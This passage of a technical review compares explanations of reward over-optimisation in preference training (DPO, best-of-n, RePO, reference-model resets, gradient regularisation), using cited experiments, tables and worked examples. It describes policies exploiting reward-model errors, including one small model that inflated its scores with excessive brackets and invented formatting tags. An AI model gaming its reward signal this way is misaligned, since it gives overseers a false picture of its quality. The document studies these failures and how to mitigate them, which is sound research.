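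The 1-billion-parameter model's results also bear on the quality of the learned signal. It moved furthest and began to over-optimise almost at once. Gao and colleagues found that the size of the policy mattered little while the size of the reward model mattered a lot. The two findings are compatible because DPO uses one network as both policy and reward model, so a larger policy is also a larger reward model.

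However, the accuracy of the implicit reward on held-out pairs had little or no relation to the win rate among models of the same size. This is only weak evidence against the view that errors in the signal cause over-optimisation, because held-out pairs can miss the errors that a policy exploits.

A preference for long answers was one obvious flaw for the policy to exploit. Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to the 2.8-billion-parameter model's training, but the model still over-optimised. They also found that a response's length predicted its implicit reward better in smaller models, and in policies that stayed close to the reference model. If a small β mainly magnified the preference for length, one might expect length to predict reward better in policies that moved further away. But the researchers measured the share of variation in implicit reward explained by length, not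 how strongly the policy favours long answers.

The probability of the preferred summaries also fell during training, as in the examples where the DPO loss lowers the probability of both responses. The win rate rose at first and declined only after a larger drop in probability. Some drop therefore seems to be a normal part of improvement.

Rafailov and colleagues used a toy problem to study where the lost probability goes. They trained a small recurrent network, which makes three choices in a row, on a single comparison. All three losses moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data. The trends were similar at β = 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5, which supports the view that the route matters more than the exponent. But the results varied a lot between repeated DPO runs, and training on a single comparison is an extreme case.

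They also give a theoretical reason why a small β could make things worse. A DPO policy implicitly assigns each unfinished response a value, which depends on the values of its possible next tokens:

β log Σ exp(Q/β)

where Q is the value of continuing with a given token, including a term for the token's probability under the reference model. When β is small, this is close to the highest Q. Suppose there are eleven possible tokens, all with a true Q of 0, and the model wrongly gives one of them a Q of 1. The error raises the value of the unfinished response by 0.15 at β = 1 and by 0.76 at β = 0.1. A small β therefore passes more of an error about one token back to the tokens before it. This is a version of the argument that exponential weighting magnifies errors, applied within a response, but the experiments don't isolate it.

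These results are now partly of historical interest because the models were small even by 2024 standards. Most of the evidence also comes from one summarisation task, although a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model showed similar trends on dialogue data.

### Correcting DPO for the policy's movement

A later paper, *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2025), reports the same decline in a newer model, Llama-3.2-3B, trained on TL;DR for two passes. A gold reward model supplied the labels and judged the results. At β = 0.01, DPO's win rate peaked after 30–40% of the data and then fell. RPO and a length-penalised DPO also declined, but χPO did not.

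Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to a weakness in DPO's hidden KL penalty. Early in training, the DPO loss is approximately the sum of a constant, a term that widens the gap between winner and loser, and a term proportional to β² times the squared gap. The squared term pulls the policy back towards the reference model. This pull matches a KL penalty's if the pairs come from the current policy, but DPO's pairs are fixed, so the match worsens as the policy changes.

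The proposed remedy, IS-DPO, multiplies each pair's loss by the product of the two responses' density ratios, up to a cap. A response's density ratio is its current probability divided by its original probability. This is importance sampling, a standard way to estimate an average over one distribution using samples from another. If both responses have fallen to a tenth of their original probability, the pair counts for a hundredth as much as it did at the start.

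The weights don't change the best gap for each pair, so a network that could fit every pair would have the same target, with the same exponent. The weights do, however, change how training approaches that target. Nguyen and colleagues found that the density ratios of the training responses shrank over time, so fewer and fewer pairs affected the policy. At β = 0.01, the policy stopped at a KL divergence of about 30 nats and the decline did not appear. They compare the effect to early stopping.

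This is evidence that the same exponent need not lead to the same failure. It is weaker evidence that IS-DPO takes a better route, because its policy ended much closer to the reference model than DPO's did. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO instead moved further from the reference model than the other methods and achieved a higher win rate. Moving less can't explain that result, though the policies again had different KL divergences.

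On a set of dialogues with β = 0.05, GPT-4 chose IS-DPO's answers over the dataset's preferred answers 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO and 67.2% for χPO. Such comparisons depend on the judge, since a trained reward model rated length-penalised DPO slightly above ordinary DPO (83.9% against 81.8%), while GPT-4 rated it far below (58.0% against 71.1%).

### Best-of-n ignores the size of the score

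Best-of-n changes the form of the weighting. Let u be the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher than a given response y, so a response at the 99th percentile has u = 0.99. Any of the n draws could be y, and best-of-n selects it if the other n − 1 draws all score lower. If ties are negligible and each single response is very improbable, the probability of selecting y is therefore

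n · π_ref(y) · u^(n−1)

and its density ratio is n · u^(n−1). With n = 100, a response at the 99th percentile becomes 37 times as probable as before, and a median response practically disappears.

Under best-of-n sampling, the density ratio cannot exceed n, however high the score. It also depends only on rank, so a response that leads by 0.01 points gets the same weight as one that leads by 10. Under exponential weighting at β = 0.1, the 0.01-point lead would multiply the response's odds by about 1.1, and the 10-point lead would multiply them by about 10^43.

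The formula still contains an exponential, since u^(n−1) equals exp((n − 1) log u). Best-of-n is therefore the RLHF target for a different reward, log u, with β = 1/(n − 1). The exponential weighting from the KL penalty remains, but the score now affects it only through its rank.

Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n also over-optimises. The example with ordinary, good and faulty responses shows how the two methods can fail in the same way. The faulty response occurs once in a million and scores 4, although its true reward is −2.

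| Method | Ordinary | Good | Faulty | Mean true reward | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF, β = 0.3 | 1.1% | 98.1% | 0.8% | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Best-of-50 | 0.5% | 99.5% | 0.005% | 1.99 | 2.26 |
| RLHF, β = 0.1737 | 0.005% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 7.37 |
| Best-of-693,000 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0.00 | 7.37 |

In the last two rows, the methods produce almost the same policy. Once the ordinary response has nearly vanished, a policy can only divide its answers between the other two, so both methods produce the same mixtures as the faulty response's share grows. Here the form of the weighting changes which parameter the developer adjusts but has almost no effect on the outcome. Best-of-n has a slight advantage near the peak because it removes the ordinary response before the faulty one becomes common.

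However, β and n have very different scales. Matching RLHF at β = 0.1, a common setting, would take best-of-n about 8.5 million draws per prompt, which is impractical for almost everyone. At a more practical n of 1,000, a one-in-a-million fault appears in at most 0.1% of answers. In practice, then, best-of-n offers some protection against rare faults because strong optimisation takes so many draws.

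### Why more reward levels matter

With more than three responses, the two methods can produce very different policies at the same KL divergence. In the next example, I move a small part of the good response's probability to a fourth response with a slightly higher score.

| Response | Reference probability | Learned score | Best-of-5,000 | RLHF, β = 0.1763 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0 | 0% | 0.006% |
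| Good | 9.9% | 2 | 0.7% | 53% |
| Uncommon | 0.1% | 2.2 | 98.8% | 1.7% |
| Very rare | 0.0001% | 4 | 0.5% | 45% |

Both policies are about 6.8 nats from the reference model. Best-of-n nearly always produces the uncommon response, because 5,000 draws usually include it and seldom include the very rare one. RLHF rarely produces the uncommon response, because its lead of 0.2 points is too small to make up for its lower reference probability. The very rare response has a lead of 2 points, which nearly makes up for its rarity.

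The better policy depends on where the reward model is wrong. If the very rare response is faulty, with a true reward of −2, and the other scores are correct, best-of-n has a mean true reward of 2.18 and RLHF only 0.19. If the uncommon response is the faulty one and the very rare response's score of 4 is correct, the means are −1.94 for best-of-n and 2.84 for RLHF. Ignoring the size of the score protects against large errors on rare responses, but it gives small errors on more common ones as much influence as real improvements.

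The form of the weighting can matter a great deal even at equal KL divergence, but a gentler form isn't always safer. Real reward models give many different scores, and only experiments can show which kind of error dominates in them.

### Training without preference odds or a reference model

Some preference methods abandon the exponent 1/β altogether. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *RePO*, start from SimPO, which has no reference model and compares responses by their average log-probability per token. Let M be the winner's average minus the loser's. SimPO's loss is

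−log σ(β(M − γ))

where γ is a margin by which the winner should lead. When βγ is large and a clear majority of the labels favours one response, the loss is lowest near M = γ + log(preference odds − 1)/β. For two responses of 500 tokens, the preference odds minus one therefore enter with the exponent 500/β.

RePO (a different method from RPO) is the limit of SimPO as β goes to infinity. Its loss is γ − M while the margin M is below γ, and zero once M reaches γ. In this limit the exponent is zero, and the same margin minimises the expected loss however large or small the majority is.

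Wu and colleagues trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B on responses to UltraFeedback prompts. They measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended instructions. Raising β in SimPO makes the best margin depend less on the size of a clear majority. SimPO improved as β rose from 1 to 10, and the gains then levelled off. RePO's win rates, 51.1% for the Llama model and 66.6% for the Gemma model, were about the same as SimPO's with a large β.

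With the exponent removed, the win rate still rose and then fell as Wu and colleagues raised γ, while the average margin on the training pairs kept growing. This kind of decline therefore does not require a power of the preference odds.

A defender of the exponential account can answer that RePO's requirement is still exponential in another sense. With γ = 0.3 and responses of 500 tokens, the winner's log-probability must exceed the loser's by 150 nats, which makes the winner e^150 times as probable. Raising γ has much the same effect as lowering β in SLiC, since both require a larger gap. Pairs that have passed the margin no longer affect the policy, and in one run these made up 48% of pairs at step 200 and 58% at step 400. A larger γ keeps more pairs active in training, so it may do harm through ordinary overfitting.

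*Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) tests some of these choices separately. On a summarisation task, IPO's squared loss produced better policies than DPO's logistic loss, and removing the reference model from the loss made the policies slightly but consistently worse.

IPO uses a gentler weighting, based on the chance of winning instead of the log-odds, but Agarwal and colleagues attribute its better results to the curvature of its loss. The logistic loss flattens as the gap grows, with a curvature of 0.25 when the scaled gap is zero and only 0.0025 when it is 6, so a policy can be far from its target and still have nearly the lowest possible loss. The squared loss that IPO uses has the same curvature everywhere, so a low loss guarantees that the policy is close to the target on responses like those in the data. On this account, IPO does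 better because training gets closer to its target. The experiment can't show whether this explanation is right, because IPO's weighting also changes the target.

### Resetting the reference model

For reinforcement learning, there is a way to change the route that should leave the target alone. The developer trains with a fairly large β for a while, makes the current policy the new reference model, and repeats. If each stage reaches its target, stage k multiplies the previous policy by exp(r/β), so

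π_k(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(k · r(y) / β)

Here π_ref is the original reference model. Five stages at β = 0.3 should therefore give the same result as one long stage at β = 0.06.

Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared the two on TL;DR. They used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard to label about 278,000 pairs of summaries, and trained a proxy reward model on these labels. They then trained policies against the proxy with a version of GRPO that does not divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, resetting the reference model every 200 steps.

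With a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy, the run with resets at β = 0.3 and the run without them at β = 0.06 had similar proxy rewards after 1,200 steps, but the gold reward was significantly higher with resets. (Those 1,200 steps contain six stages, so the matching value would be 0.3/6 = 0.05, which is close to the 0.06 used.) Ackermann and colleagues also plotted the gold reward against the KL divergence from the initial model for fixed values of β from 0.03 to 0.08, and none matched the resets.

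The table gives the share of comparisons with reference summaries that each policy won, according to the gold model.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets | GRPO | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
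| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets helped GRPO substantially in three of the four models and made no clear difference to DPO. They also did better than a schedule that kept the original reference model and divided β by the current stage number. That schedule has the same ideal target as the resets at every stage, and it improved on a fixed β.

This is the clearest evidence so far that the exponent alone does not explain over-optimisation. It also complicates Gao and colleagues' finding that a KL penalty affects the gold reward only by changing how far the policy moves.

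But the two targets are equal only if the penalty is an ordinary KL divergence. Ackermann and colleagues put the penalty directly into the loss, using their software's standard estimate. If this is GRPO's usual estimate, Vojnovic and Yun's analysis implies a target that isn't exponential. For two equally probable responses whose scores differ by one point, the target odds would then be about 33 to 1 after one stage at β = 0.06, and about 2,700 to 1 after five stages at β = 0.3. With an ordinary KL penalty, they would be about 17 million to 1 in both cases. The resets may therefore have changed the target as well as the path training took towards it.

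### Sharp peaks and flat ones

Ackermann and colleagues explain the advantage of resets by the shape of the reward around the policy. They assume that true quality changes gradually between similar responses, so if a reward model gives two nearly identical responses very different scores, at least one score must be wrong. A policy that exploits such an error is on a sharp peak, where a small change to its parameters would greatly reduce the reward. On a flat peak, the reward model is more likely to be accurate.

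They tested this by following one Pythia run through several resets. To measure sharpness, they changed the policy's parameters at random 32 times and recorded the largest fall in reward. After each reset, the reward rose quickly and the gradient, which measures how strongly the reward responds to the parameters, became large. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, the peak flattened, and the reward model more accurately predicted the gold model's preferences between the policy's own responses. The next stage therefore began where the reward model was more reliable. Longer stages generally gave a higher gold reward for a given KL divergence, but required more training.

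In this account, both errors in the signal and the route of training matter. The reward model is the same in every run, but only some routes lead to responses that it scores inaccurately. The account might also explain why resets didn't help DPO, which has no separate reward model with sharp peaks to avoid, although Ackermann and colleagues only speculate about this.

The proof assumes that responses are points in a continuous space and that the policy draws them from a normal distribution, neither of which is true of text. A flat peak may also be wrong if the reward model makes a broad error, such as overrating every long answer by a similar amount.

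A more direct test is gradient regularisation, which penalises large gradients during training. Training maximises the policy's average score minus a multiple of the squared size of the gradient. At an exact maximum of the average score, the gradient is zero and so is the penalty, so the penalty steers training towards flatter regions without changing the ideal policy.

Ackermann and colleagues tried this without a KL penalty on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the answers. The table shows win rates against reference answers.

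| Method | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| KL penalty with resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The first and last rows have the same ideal target, a policy that always gives the top-scoring response, but their results differ by up to 15 percentage points. Resets no longer had a consistent advantage over a fixed reference model. When the researchers repeated the whole process twice more for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, resets did worse than the plain KL penalty once and better once. Gradient regularisation beat the KL penalty all three times, by 1.6 to 3.2 points.

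A similar result appeared in experiments that used an imperfect score but no preference data, so there were no preference odds to magnify. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was trained on school mathematics using scores from another language model. With no penalty, its accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It rose to 55.5% with a KL penalty and to 67.8% with gradient regularisation. In runs with a smaller policy, the unregularised model learned to raise its scores with excessive brackets and invented formatting tags. The runs with gradient regularisation also used a higher learning rate, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled.

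### Results against predictions

These experiments measure quality rather than variety, so none of them tests the view that a correctly learned target is too narrow. The table compares their results with the other three views.

| Change | Result | View it supports | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower β in DPO, IPO and SLiC (Rafailov and colleagues) | Win rate rises and then falls | Errors in the signal, magnified or not | The losses move the policy different distances at the same β |
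| More training at a fixed, small β (Rafailov and colleagues) | Win rate often peaks after a quarter of the data | Training route | A small β also lets the policy keep moving |
| Weight pairs by density ratio (Nguyen and colleagues) | No decline at β = 0.01 | Training route | Policies are not at equal KL divergence |
| Best-of-n instead of exponential weighting of scores | Still over-optimises | Errors in the signal | Best-of-n also strongly favours the highest scores |
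| No reference model or preference odds (Wu and colleagues) | Win rate still rises and then falls | Errors in the signal or training route | The loss still asks for very large gaps, and γ changes which pairs count |
| Squared instead of logistic loss (Agarwal and colleagues) | Better policies | Magnified errors or training route | The loss changes both the target and how easily training reaches it |
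| Reset the reference model (Ackermann and colleagues) | Similar proxy reward, higher gold reward | Training route, together with errors in the signal | GRPO's penalty may make the targets differ |
| Penalise large gradients (Ackermann and colleagues) | Higher win rate with the same ideal target | Training route, together with errors in the signal | Different learning rates, and no comparison at equal KL divergence |
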